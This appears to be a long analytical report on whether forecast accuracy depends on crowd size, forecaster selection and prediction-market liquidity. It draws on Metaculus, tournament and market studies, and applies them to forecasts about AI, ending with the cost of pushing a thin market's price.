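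| Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over to long-term AI questions? | Yes, at least for people who have studied AI | At least partly, or a larger crowd would be no safer | No |

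## Whether a forecast improves as more people contribute to it

A larger group usually forecasts better than a smaller one, but most of the improvement comes from the first five or ten people. After that, accuracy depends more on who the forecasters are and how much their mistakes overlap than on how many there are. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions that resolved within a year, and none of it comes from questions about AI decades from now.

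### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Suppose two people forecast an event that then happens, one at 40% and the other at 80%. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. Their mean forecast, 60%, scores 0.16. The mean forecast always scores at least as well as its contributors do on average, and the improvement (here 0.04) equals the variance of their forecasts.

Many people don't expect averaging to reduce error. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, told 96 adults about five people who forecast attendance at a film series, with typical errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 answered 30. That is correct only if all five always err in the same direction. Whenever one guesses too high and another too low, some of the error cancels.

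The guarantee is modest because it compares the group with its average member. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) uses a similar standard, which is whether the crowd's expected squared error is lower than that of a randomly chosen member. A group can meet that standard and still be less accurate than its best member, as the pair above is less accurate than the person at 80%.

To see how much a tenth or a hundredth person adds, suppose there is a best possible forecast given today's evidence, and each person misses it by some error. Let s² be the variance of one person's errors and r the correlation between any two people's errors. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the sum of n people's errors contains s² once for each person and rs² once for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

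s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The (1 − r)/n part shrinks as people join. The r part stays, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

Dividing s² by this variance gives n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the *effective number of forecasters*, which is how many fully independent people would be as precise as the actual group. The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), and *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) gives the formula in this form.

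| People | Effective number if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.6 | Share of the possible improvement over one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 67% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 90% |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 97% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 99.9% |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is r = 0.3, ten people are equivalent to 2.7 independent forecasters and a hundred to 3.3. If one person is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of ten is off by about 12 and the average of a hundred by about 11. Adding more people would not bring the error much below 11.

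The last column of the table is the same for every r because averaging n people's forecasts removes (1 − r)(1 − 1/n) of the variance, while an unlimited crowd would remove 1 − r. A group of n people therefore achieves 1 − 1/n of the possible reduction. The correlation determines how large that possible reduction is, but not how quickly a growing group approaches it. This assumes equally accurate people, a plain mean and forecasts made at the same time. An aggregate that gives extra weight to the newest forecasts, as Metaculus's does, will approach the limit more slowly.

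The classic example of an accurate large crowd is Francis Galton's report that nearly 800 people at a country fair guessed an ox's weight and their average was within a pound of the truth. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) describes that result as quite atypical, after comparing more than ten thousand forecasting contests among professional economists in the United States. The crowd's average error was around 20%, which was better than the 31% from a standard statistical method but worse than the 15% average error of the contest winners. The economists' forecasts also didn't scatter evenly around the true value, so averaging them removed only part of the error. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a shared bias of this kind in forecasts of AI risk.

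Averaging leaves shared errors in place, so adding a less accurate forecaster can help more than adding a more accurate one. If a forecaster's error variance is 1, averaging with an equally accurate colleague whose errors correlate with theirs at 0.8 reduces the variance only to 0.90. Averaging with someone whose error variance is 1.5, but whose errors correlate at only 0.2, reduces it to 0.75. Broomell and Budescu credit an earlier model by Hogarth with the general point that an additional expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be more useful than one with a better individual record.

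Averages also tend to be too close to 50%. If several people reach 70% from different evidence, all their evidence together may justify more than 70%. Organisers therefore sometimes push the aggregate away from 50%, which forecasters call *extremising*. Atanasov and colleagues did so by raising the odds to a power. Based on earlier results, they chose 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite teams, which turns 70% into about 78% and 75% respectively. A power of 1.5 would also turn a 3% chance of extinction from AI into about 0.5%, but there are no resolved questions about extinction from which to set the power, so the adjustment is unsupported for such forecasts.

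### Accuracy as the group grows

In football forecasts, random groups improve with size roughly in line with the arithmetic. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, used a 2004 contest in which 2,231 people gave probabilities for American football games. The biggest improvements came from the first few extra people. Only 16% of participants beat the average random group of five, 5% beat a group of ten, and six people beat the whole crowd. Even a slight gain beyond ten people could explain the drop from 5% to six people, because a small improvement overtakes many good forecasters when their scores are similar.

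In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri found that the improvement levelled off in fantasy soccer, where each participant picks a team of real players and names one as captain each week. The captain earns double points if he plays well. Copying one random participant's choice of captain would have earned an average of 212 points over the 2012/13 season. Following the most popular choice among about 30 random participants would have earned around 280, roughly the same as the most popular choice among all 61,635.

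Metaculus offers closer evidence, because its users give probabilities for events in the news. One researcher compared 626 resolved yes-or-no questions with horizons of no more than a year. He or she used each question's aggregate forecast from a quarter of the way through its lifetime, to limit the effect of later news. The Brier score was 0.012 lower on average with each doubling of the number of forecasters. Going from 8 people to 128 would lower it by 0.048, about the difference in score between perfectly calibrated forecasts of 73% and 82%.

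That estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.026 to +0.002, so the data are also compatible with no improvement. Only 25 questions had fewer than twelve forecasters, and 11 of those had fewer than eight. With 11 questions, if the aggregate gave one event an 80% chance and it didn't happen, the average score would be 0.055 worse than if it had, which is more than the entire estimated gain from 8 to 128 people. The published breakdown by number of forecasters also adds up to 825 questions instead of 626, with no explanation.

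Popular questions may also be easier or harder than neglected ones. The researcher therefore followed the same questions as more people joined:

| Forecasters so far | Brier score on 163 questions that reached 32–90 forecasters | Brier score on about 30 questions that reached more than 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 | – |
| 4 | 0.232 | – |
| 8 | 0.197 | 0.198 |
| 16 | 0.193 | 0.178 |
| 32 | 0.179 | 0.193 |
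| 64 | – | 0.180 |
| 90 | – | 0.173 |

On the 163 questions, more than half of the improvement came between four forecasters and eight. On the 30 busier ones, the score was worse with 32 people than with 16, though the difference is probably noise. Later forecasters also had more recent news, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the number of forecasters. The researcher concluded that an aggregate of ten people's forecasts deserves nearly as much confidence as an aggregate of thirty.

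The aggregates kept moving, though, by an average of 11.6 percentage points between the second forecaster and the fourth, and by 7.4 between the 16th and the 32nd. An aggregate can therefore change quite a lot without becoming much more accurate. If an AI forecast goes from 20% to 27% after a dozen new people join, that doesn't necessarily mean they knew something the earlier forecasters didn't.

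A Metaculus employee later used individual forecasts to separate the effect of crowd size from that of question difficulty. The employee took questions that had at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of their lifetime, drew 5,000 random samples of each size (five people, ten people and so on), and recalculated the aggregate for each sample to estimate how accurate the forecast on the same question would have been with fewer people. The average score improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. Going from 100 to 200 helped almost as much, in percentage terms, as going from 10 to 20.

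This looks more favourable to large crowds than the formula, under which the step from 100 to 200 yields only half a percent of the possible improvement. Timing probably explains part of the difference. A small sample often misses the newest forecasts, which tend to be better because the outcome is closer, so small groups look worse than they would if everyone forecast on the same day. On one question, though, larger samples scored worse because they were more likely to include forecasts made around 10 March, which were worse than those from 25 February.

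Another problem makes small groups look more accurate than they are. The five people in a sample could all see the aggregate of the 150 or more forecasters on the real question, so they may have used information that five people working alone wouldn't have. The two problems bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The samples also give some idea of how much a forecast's accuracy depends on who happens to take part. Scores varied a lot between samples of five and much less between samples of thirty, but samples larger than thirty were hardly more consistent. This matters for AI forecasts because readers normally see only one panel's number. A panel of eight might be nearly as accurate as a panel of thirty on average, but a different eight people could have produced a noticeably better or worse forecast.

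AI questions also seem to leave more room for improvement than the average question. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI, which is not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. More forecasters would help if the remaining error came from individual mistakes, but very little if it came from developments that surprised almost everyone.

### A few good forecasters against a large crowd

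The same employee's analysis in the Metaculus Journal found that the average forecast improved the aggregate, but the average user made it slightly worse. Both can be true because a small number of people make many of the forecasts, and most of these prolific users helped. An organiser who doubles the number of participants by attracting people who each forecast once or twice may improve the forecast very little.

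Goldstein and colleagues found that they could pick out a better crowd in advance. They ranked fantasy soccer participants by how many earlier seasons they had played and how well they had done in them, then let the top-ranked ones vote on the captain. Every top group of up to 10,000 people earned more than 300 points, compared with about 280 for the whole crowd. Pooling the votes helped as well as selecting the voters, since 93% of the top 10,000 scored 300 or less with their own choices.

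They also built a simple model of why adding people can make a group less accurate. The best participant picks the better of two players 80% of the time, and each further participant is slightly less accurate, with accuracy falling towards 50%. If everyone has one vote, the majority is right most often with 61 voters, even though the 60th is right only 59% of the time. Beyond that, each new vote adds more noise than information, and with thousands of voters the majority does worse than the best individual. The exact best group size depends on the invented numbers and on the assumption that people choose independently. Giving weaker voters less weight would avoid much of the decline.

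In other data, very small groups have been enough. Mannes and colleagues used nearly 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 forecasts of the US economy six months ahead, made between 1969 and 2009. They ranked people by past accuracy and averaged the top few. Groups of three to six did better than the top-ranked individual almost every time, and at least as well as the whole panel. Relying on one top forecaster is risky. In their example, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in the second half of 2005, but ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year.

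The most relevant test for AI forecasting panels is Atanasov and colleagues' study of a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies, because it used probabilities for world events. Forecasters who finished in the top 2% of their group in one season became "elite" forecasters, or superforecasters, in the next. In the final season, both kinds of crowd answered 136 questions. The scores below use the Brier scale from 0 to 2:

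| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters | Elite advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams stating probabilities | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |

The elite teams were better at telling which events would happen, giving higher probabilities to those that did and lower ones to those that didn't, but they weren't better calibrated.

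Atanasov and colleagues then tested smaller elite crowds. A plain average of all ten elite teams' forecasts scored 0.166, where lower is better. With only two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the average score rose to 0.176, so removing about four-fifths of the forecasters made the score 6% worse. A plain average of more than 300 ordinary forecasters scored 0.228. All ten pairs of elite teams they tried also beat the ordinary crowd's best aggregate, which gave more weight to people with good records.

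This is good evidence that a few dozen skilled people can beat several hundred others on short-term questions. It is weaker evidence that skill alone explains the difference, because the elite forecasters worked in teams with one another, which may have improved their forecasts. They were also unusually active, answering more than 70% of the questions on average and making over five forecasts on each. A panel that meets once to discuss AI risk doesn't put in that sustained effort. The median question lasted 82 days, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that long-term trends and rare events need separate tests.

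Selecting the best forecasters looks less effective on Metaculus. The employee ranked users by the reputation they had before each question opened, then recalculated the aggregate using only the top 5, 10 and so on up to 30. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, these groups did worse on average than the full crowd. Leaving out the users with the lowest reputations also made the aggregate slightly worse.

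The conflict with the tournament is smaller than it seems, because the full Metaculus crowd includes its best forecasters, while the tournament's ordinary crowd no longer did. When the employee compared the best thirty on Metaculus with everyone else, the best thirty won on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but the best five still lost. This may be partly because someone in a large crowd is always updating, whereas five people's forecasts can be weeks out of date. The reputation score also rewards participation, not just accuracy, and new users start with a low score, so the "worst" forecasters were often new users.

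An organiser who has both kinds of forecaster can use both. Another Metaculus aggregate gives better forecasters more weight without ignoring the others, and also extremises the result. It beat the ordinary aggregate and the select groups in most comparisons. We can't tell from Metaculus's data how much of the improvement came from the weights and how much from the extremising.

Individual accuracy may not be the best basis for choosing forecasters. A person who copies the crowd gets a good score but adds nothing to the group's forecast. Someone who says 5% when the crowd says 90% may get a terrible score but move the aggregate in the right direction. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measures how much each person improves the group's forecast and gives weight only to those who improve it. With 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events, this method did better than weighting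 people by their own accuracy.

### Choosing people who have no record on AI

All of these methods need resolved questions, usually a lot of them, because one result is very little evidence of skill. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at about 0.7 with their accuracy in the next, but at only about 0.13 with the accuracy of any single forecast. Luck explains much of the difference, since even an excellent forecaster who says 70% will look wrong three times in ten. So if an AI milestone arrives in the year somebody predicted, that alone is weak evidence that they forecast well.

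Atanasov and colleagues found lower correlations between seasons, about 0.4 for people stating probabilities and 0.2 for traders. They excluded the elite forecasters, which made the remaining people more alike and any correlation harder to detect. Even so, trading profits seem like a poor basis for choosing an AI panel, because a single large bet can determine a trader's profits.

Without a record on long-term AI questions, organisers have to use something else:

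- **A record on other questions.** Superforecasters have one, but it helps only if short-term skill carries over.
- **Knowledge of AI.** This seems an obvious requirement, but Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier research in which education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy.
- **The quality of people's reasoning.** *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* ranks thirty forecasts on a question by features of the written explanations and pools only the top ten or twenty. Its combined measures still have to learn from earlier, resolved questions which features go with accuracy.
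- **Personal impressions.** Mannes and colleagues warn that confidence and talkativeness often mislead people who are looking for expertise. They think people can usually pick out the better members of a group, though not the best one.

A selection method that fails to identify better forecasters does little harm if the ten people it chooses are as good as a random ten, which already get 90% of the possible improvement from averaging. The main danger is a method that also selects people who think alike.

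The variance formula gives an idea of how much more accurate the members of a small chosen group must be for the group to match a large open crowd. Suppose a crowd of 1,000 has an error correlation of 0.3. Ten chosen people with the same correlation need an individual error variance about 19% lower than the crowd's to match it. If choosing them raises their correlation to 0.4, they need one 35% lower, and at 0.5 they need one 45% lower. Ten people recruited through the same professional circle, who have read and discussed the same report, might well be more accurate individually and still produce a worse forecast than a crowd of less careful people, or they might produce a much better one. Without outcomes, nobody can measure their accuracy or the correlation of their errors.

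The evidence supports the selection view's claim that a small group can be good enough, and on short-term questions it mostly supports the claim that a well-chosen group is better. But those studies chose forecasters using long records of past results, and the selection view is harder to apply to AI forecasts without such records. Atanasov and colleagues call finding elite forecasters with little or no historical data the main remaining challenge. The same evidence also weakens the discount view, because it gives little reason to think that going from 30 people to 300 would make an AI forecast much better, unless the newcomers bring different information.

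### An experiment that would separate size from skill

A direct test would start with a few thousand volunteers and a long list of AI questions that resolve over the next one to five years. The organisers would randomly assign people to groups of 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300, with many groups of each small size to measure how much the results depend on who is in the group. Everyone would forecast the same questions on the same dates without seeing other people's answers, so no group would have easier questions, later news or the chance to borrow from the crowd.

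Alongside the random groups, the organisers would form groups of ten chosen by general forecasting record, by knowledge of AI and by the quality of their written reasoning. They would have to fix the selection rules and the pooling formula before any question resolved. Some of the selected groups would discuss the questions and others would work alone, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of discussion.

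Testing whether more contributors improve a forecast is hard mainly because it takes many questions. The Metaculus estimate implies that going from 10 people to 80 improves the Brier score by 0.036 on its 0-to-1 scale. Roughly 50 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, if the gap between two groups' scores varies from question to question about as much as it did between Atanasov and colleagues' two types of market. For a single doubling, the estimated improvement is 0.012, and the same chance of detecting it would take about 450 questions. Both counts assume that the questions are unrelated, but one surprising model release could decide dozens of AI questions at once, so a real test would need more.

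After five years, the organisers would know how much the number of forecasters and how they were selected matter for AI questions that resolve within that time. For forecasts about 2050 or 2100, they could compare how far the groups disagree, but they could not yet tell which was right.

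## How well thinly traded markets predict

Thin markets often predict better than their small turnover would suggest. Studies of markets with 10 or 20 traders mostly found sensible prices, and two larger studies found no sign that more trading makes prices more accurate. But most of the questions studied resolved within months, and some of the studies leave out the thinnest markets, which have their own problems even when every trader is honestly trying to make money.

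### What a thin market's price leaves out

Suppose the best offer to buy a contract is 30 cents and the best offer to sell is 50. The latest price will be 30 if the next trader sells and 50 if the next trader buys, so the published probability can jump by 20 points without anyone changing their mind. This is how the odds on the Kalshi contract mentioned earlier could jump by that much or more.

If the true chance is 40% and the published price jumps between 30% and 50%, each price is 10 points off, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score. With a gap of 40 points, each price is 20 points off, which adds 0.04. That is nearly twice the advantage that elite forecasters had over ordinary ones in the intelligence agencies' tournament (about 0.02 on the same scale). Publishing the midpoint between the offers stops the jumping, but it doesn't help much when the gap is very wide, because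 the midpoint between 10 and 90 is 50 whatever traders believe.

The latest trade may also be old. To calculate daily Brier scores, Hypermind (2026), a company that runs prediction markets, carries the last price forward on days without trades. Its calibration figures use only actual trades. Such figures give little weight to a market where nobody trades for a month, although anyone who checks it that month sees an outdated price.

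Many opinions never reach the market. With offers to buy at 30 and sell at 50, people who put the chance at 35%, 40% or 45% have no reason to accept either one. They could post their own offer, for instance to buy at 38, but then anyone can accept it. If OpenAI publishes something overnight that makes the event unlikely, the first person to read it can sell to them at 38. Posting the offer also ties up money, possibly for years. A forecaster pool includes these opinions because someone who believes 40% can enter 40%.

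### Markets with a dozen or two traders

Manifold's *Track Record and Accuracy* tells users that markets with few traders work "very reliably" and cites an experiment on rowing. In that experiment, reported in *Prediction Markets* (2007), Christiansen ran play-money markets with no prizes on races at five regattas in the summer of 2006. Club rowing gets almost no press coverage, so the rowers themselves had most of the useful knowledge. The final data covered 38 markets and 183 active traders.

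Market prices were accurate for crews with little chance of winning. At the close of trading, 243 crews had prices below 5%, averaging 1.73%, and four of them (1.65%) won. Markets with 16 or more traders were well calibrated overall. In smaller markets, the favourites won more often than their prices implied.

Christiansen blames this on the small number of trades. All the crews in a race started at the same price, and each contract bought raised the price by only 10 cents on a scale of $100. In a ten-crew race in Poznań, five people made one purchase each. Poland, the eventual favourite, rose from 10% to just 18%. The five traders may have been much more confident than that, but five purchases couldn't move the price far enough to show it.

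The threshold of 16 traders is based on very little data. Christiansen split the 38 markets into four groups of 7 to 12, and warns that this is too few for firm conclusions. A British crew priced at 95% fell ill on the morning of its race and withdrew, and that one upset made the markets with more than twenty traders look worse than the smaller ones.

Calibration was also an easy test to pass. If nobody had traded on the ten-crew race, every crew would have stayed at 10% and exactly one in ten would have won, so the market would have been perfectly calibrated. An earlier experiment at Hewlett-Packard, which Christiansen describes, is better evidence that a few traders can add information. In it, twelve markets with 7 to 26 participants predicted the company's sales better than its official forecasts did.

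Manifold reports a similar result from its own, much larger collection of markets, where calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. The Manifold market on the first general AI system has 23 traders, so it is just large enough by this standard. The company had not yet analysed whether the amount of money in a market matters.

Other analyses of Manifold are less favourable. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that prices were biased towards "yes" by about 8 percentage points early in a market's life, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near resolution. Markets with the most trading were no more accurate than the others, and early on they were less accurate. If the same bias affects questions about AI in the 2030s, which are still at an early stage, their probabilities are too high, and extra traders wouldn't correct them.

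*Manifold Markets isn't very good* reports that Manifold's markets did worse than a simple average of forecasts from the same number of people in a contest run on Scott Alexander's blog. One contest is not much evidence, but the result is what one would expect if a market fails to capture many of its participants' opinions.

### When a program takes the other side

An automated market maker should help when traders are scarce, because people can trade without waiting for someone to take the other side. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning more than 1,300 people to one of two play-money markets on the same 147 questions about world events. One market used an order book and the other used Hanson's market maker. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, the market maker scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245, a 14% improvement. If the two designs were equally good,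 a difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Compared with the market maker, the order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life. Hanson had predicted this pattern, but the analysis that found it was exploratory. The correlation between the number of traders and the difference in scores was only 0.17, so the number of traders accounts for about 3% of the variation. The median question had 74 traders in one market and 80 in the other. An AI market with ten active traders is well below the range where this experiment has much data.

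The market maker's formula shows why it is only a partial cure. If traders have bought Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts, the price of "yes", as a share of the payout, is

e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The operator chooses b, and a larger b makes the price harder to move. In the experiment, b was 250 and each contract paid $100 in play money. At a price of 50%, 100 "yes" contracts cost about $55 each, and buying them raised the price to roughly 60%. Traders began with $10,000. A trader who spent all of it on one question could move the price from 50% to about 66%. Moving it from 50% to 90% took about $40,000, the starting balances of four traders.

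With few traders, the price can get stuck too close to where it began, as it did in Poznań. Even the market of 122 elite traders in the following season seems to have had this problem. When Atanasov and colleagues pushed its prices away from 50%, with the same adjustment they used for the elite teams, the score improved from 0.173 to 0.161.

A smaller b would let four or five people move the price as far as they think right, but it would also let one mistaken person do the same. The operator has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade. The operator also has to cover the program's losses to well-informed traders, which can reach about $17,000 on a question if b is 250 and the starting price is 50%. That costs nothing in play money, but with real money somebody has to provide it.

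### Whether more trading makes prices more accurate

In *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?* (2007), Paul Tetlock studied TradeSports, an exchange where people bet on events such as a baseball game or the day's close of the Dow Jones index. (He is not Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for research on superforecasters.) A program recorded prices and open offers about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. Tetlock compared contracts by the gap between buy and sell offers, the number of offers, and the amount of trading.

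Prices were nearly right on average. Contracts on unlikely events were priced slightly too high and those on likely events slightly too low, a common pattern in betting. This bias was no smaller in more heavily traded contracts, and in five of six comparisons it was larger.

Busier contracts also reacted more slowly to news. Tetlock used changes in the exchange's fees and pricing rules to separate the effect of liquidity from its causes. According to the estimates, if a contract that will eventually pay out is priced at 55, narrowing the gap between buy and sell offers from 4 points to 2 would be enough to stop the price from rising to 60 in the next half hour.

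Tetlock's explanation is that people who post offers don't withdraw them quickly enough. Suppose there are offers to sell 500 contracts at 55 when the home team scores. People who saw the score start buying, but the price stays at 55 until they have bought all 500. If only 20 were on offer, the price would jump almost at once. The trading records fit this account. When trades came in quick succession during an event, people who accepted offers made more than 1% on average at the expense of those who had posted them. In quiet periods before an event, those who had posted offers made money, and their offers kept uninformed trades from moving the price too far.

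This mechanism probably matters less for AI markets, because a contract on AGI may go weeks without news, while news about a baseball game arrives every few minutes. The people posting offers may also have changed. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that successful traders tend to post offers, while unsuccessful ones tend to accept them.

Tetlock also left out any contract with less than $100 traded or on offer, or with a gap of more than 10 points, because it had no well-established price. The Kalshi contract whose odds could jump by 20 points would have failed that test. The group with the most trading began at 500 contracts, which could pay out $5,000 in total. The study therefore shows that, among markets with a well-established price, somewhat larger ones aren't much more accurate than small ones.

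*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* reaches a similar result with recent data. Decker (2026) found that markets with more money were not systematically more accurate. Because popular questions may be easier or harder than others, Decker also studied money that reached markets by luck. Suppose two people bet on opposite sides of an election priced at 50%. One also trades on New York's weather and the other on basketball. Whoever wins the election bet will probably put some of the winnings into their other market, so extra money arrives there for reasons unrelated to the weather or the basketball. In the short run, this extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy.

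The money came from people who already traded in those markets or similar ones, so we can't infer from the result what happens when informed traders are absent. Decker also thinks it possible, even probable, that people invest in better forecasts when they expect a larger market.

Polymarket's own figures seem to show that thinly traded markets predict worse, but Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. In March 2026, its scores ranged from 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000 in trades to 0.02 for those with more than $1 million. A market that gives 3% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.0009, and a popular election with twenty candidates contains many such contracts. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) reports a score of 0.025 a day before resolution, which looks far better than superforecasters' scores, but notes that theirs came from harder questions.

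### A million questions and one AI market

The largest test so far, published by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues in the journal PNAS in 2026, covers about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The questions span twelve domains, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, according to the abstract, which appears in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that good calibration appears early, when information is still scarce.

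This is strong evidence against dismissing prediction markets altogether, but much weaker evidence about a particular thin market on AI. The PNAS abstract reports systematic over- or underestimation in some "highly consequential areas". Good calibration overall can hide large errors in a small category. Suppose thin AI markets make up 1% of all markets priced at 30%, and their events happen only 10% of the time. If the other 99% are perfectly calibrated, events in the whole group still happen 29.8% of the time.

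Errors in opposite directions also cancel out when calibration is measured. If a market gives 40% to each of two events whose real chances are 20% and 60%, the pair looks perfectly calibrated, although both prices are 20 points off.

Sorting the million questions by number of traders would settle much of the dispute between the selection view and the discount view. The count should include only people active at the time of the forecast, such as those who had traded in the previous month, because a market that ends with 500 traders may have had six when a journalist quoted it. Bands of 1–5, 6–15, 16–50, 51–200 and more than 200 traders would cover the relevant range, with separate results for prices a month, six months and a year before resolution. Each band would need a Brier score, a calibration figure, the typical gap between buy and sell offers, and the age of the latest trade.

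Differences in question difficulty would still complicate the comparison, because people choose which questions to trade on. The cleanest test would use events that were thinly traded on one platform and heavily traded on another at the same time. If markets with 6 to 15 active traders scored within about 0.01 of busy markets on the same events, there would be little reason to discount a price because few people traded. A difference of 0.03 or more would support discounting it. A million questions should be enough for this test overall, but there may be too few matched AI questions to learn much about AI forecasts specifically.

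### When few people set the price and when few are there

A small minority of traders seems to provide most of the accuracy even in very busy markets. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* summarises a study, conducted with three colleagues, of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts that traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits, and their trades accounted for most of the price movement towards the eventual outcome. The majority did most of the trading but didn't make prices more accurate.

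To separate skill from luck, the researchers used sign randomisation, which keeps an account's trades but randomly reverses their direction many times to see how often chance alone would have done as well. If an account made twenty equal bets at 50 cents and won fifteen, random directions would do as well only about 2% of the time, so the account looks skilled. An account that won a single enormous bet at 50 cents may have made much more money, but random directions would match that result half the time.

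*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one set of events still did in a second set, compared with roughly 10% of skilled fund managers in similar studies. The second set was selected at random, so the result shows that skill carries over between events of the same period, which is easier than predicting who will do well in future years. The test also doesn't distinguish good forecasters from people who react quickly to injury news, exploit price differences between platforms or have inside information.

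Akey and colleagues are more doubtful about traders' skill on Polymarket. They too found that a small group made most of the profits, with the top 1% of profitable users taking 76.5%. But performance persisted only modestly from month to month, and they think this may reflect which accounts stayed in the sample.

Supporters of the selection view could take the 3% as proof that a market doesn't need a crowd. But a market in which 3% of 10,000 people set the price has about 300 skilled traders. A market with ten people may have none. LeCompte (2026), in *Wisdom of a Few?*, gives the skilled share as 3.1% of accounts. If traders ended up in markets at random, the numbers would look like this:

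| Traders in the market | Expected number of skilled traders | Chance that none is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 23 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 504 | 15.6 | Almost zero |

The last row matches the 504 traders on Polymarket's 2026 contract about an AGI announcement by OpenAI. But only ten accounts made its latest 25 recorded trades, so the second row may describe the current price better. Traders don't choose markets at random. Skilled ones probably trade in more markets than others, which makes a given market more likely to have at least one, but they also have good reason to prefer markets with more money to win. A trader skilled at predicting basketball injuries may also know nothing about OpenAI's plans.

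With enough money at stake, the traders who set the price can offset the bias of a very unrepresentative crowd. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 86% of Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were men and half were under 30, yet their political preferences didn't bias the prices. On PredictIt in 2016, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, people's bets followed their party more closely. The paper's explanation is that traders who care about profit can correct other people's bias only if the rules let them bet enough.

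In Siemroth's theory, a few wealthy traders can be enough to make a price accurate, because people with more money to bet have more reason to research the question and their larger bets have more influence on the price. But correcting the price in a thin AI market earns little, even though it takes little money. Someone who spends a month studying OpenAI and concludes that a 12-cent contract is worth 20 cents would expect a profit of $80 from buying 1,000 contracts, and there may not be that many for sale at 12 cents.

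Careless traders are part of what makes it worthwhile for others to research a question. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that a small market may benefit from their absence, because they push prices away from the right value, but that informed traders then have less to gain. On Polymarket, according to Gomez-Cram, the informed minority profits from the majority's losses. If an AI market attracts only six careful people, then whenever one of them wants to trade, the others have to wonder what that person knows, and they may all leave the price where it is.

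## Whether one trader can move a thin market's price and keep it there

A single trader can move the price of a thin market with very little money, and part of a small change can last for months. In busy election markets, other traders reversed such changes almost at once, as economists had mostly concluded they do. But in an experiment on hundreds of smaller markets, more than half of the effect remained after 60 days. Neither result comes from markets on AI questions that won't resolve for many years, where traders earn little by correcting a false price.

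### What a push costs, and what undoing it pays

Manifold's automated market maker uses the *constant product rule* instead of Hanson's formula. The program holds a pool of Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts, and every trade must leave Y × N unchanged. The price of "yes" is N/(N + Y), so the odds are N/Y. A pool of 100 units that starts at 50% holds 100 of each contract.

Suppose a trader spends x units on "yes". The program uses the money to create x "yes" contracts and x "no" contracts, which is safe because exactly one contract in each pair will pay out 1 unit. It adds them all to the pool, then gives the trader enough "yes" contracts to restore the product. The pool now has x more "no" contracts, so the cost of a move equals the increase in N.

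Let k be the pool size, so that N × Y = k². Multiplying both sides by the odds, N/Y, gives N² = k² × odds, or N = k√odds. The cost of raising the price is therefore

k × [√(new odds) − √(old odds)]

In a pool of 100 units, a trader would pay about 10.6 units to move the price from 50% to 55%, which raises the odds from 1 to 1.22. Moving the price from 50% to 75% raises the odds to 3 and costs about 73 units.

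The manipulator doesn't expect to lose that whole amount, because the contracts may pay out. The 10.6 units buy 20.1 contracts. If the true chance is still 50%, these are worth 10.05 units on average, so the expected loss is only 0.5. Anyone who buys "no" until the price is back at 50% can expect to gain the same 0.5. The table gives the figures for four pushes, assuming that the original price was right:

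| Push, in a pool of 100 units | Cost to the manipulator | Manipulator's expected loss (and corrector's expected profit) | Money the corrector ties up | Corrector's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 8.7 | 1.6 | 62 | 2.6% |
| 50% to 55% | 10.6 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5.3% |
| 50% to 75% | 73 | 15.5 | 42 | 37% |
| 50% to 90% | 200 | 67 | 67 | 100% |

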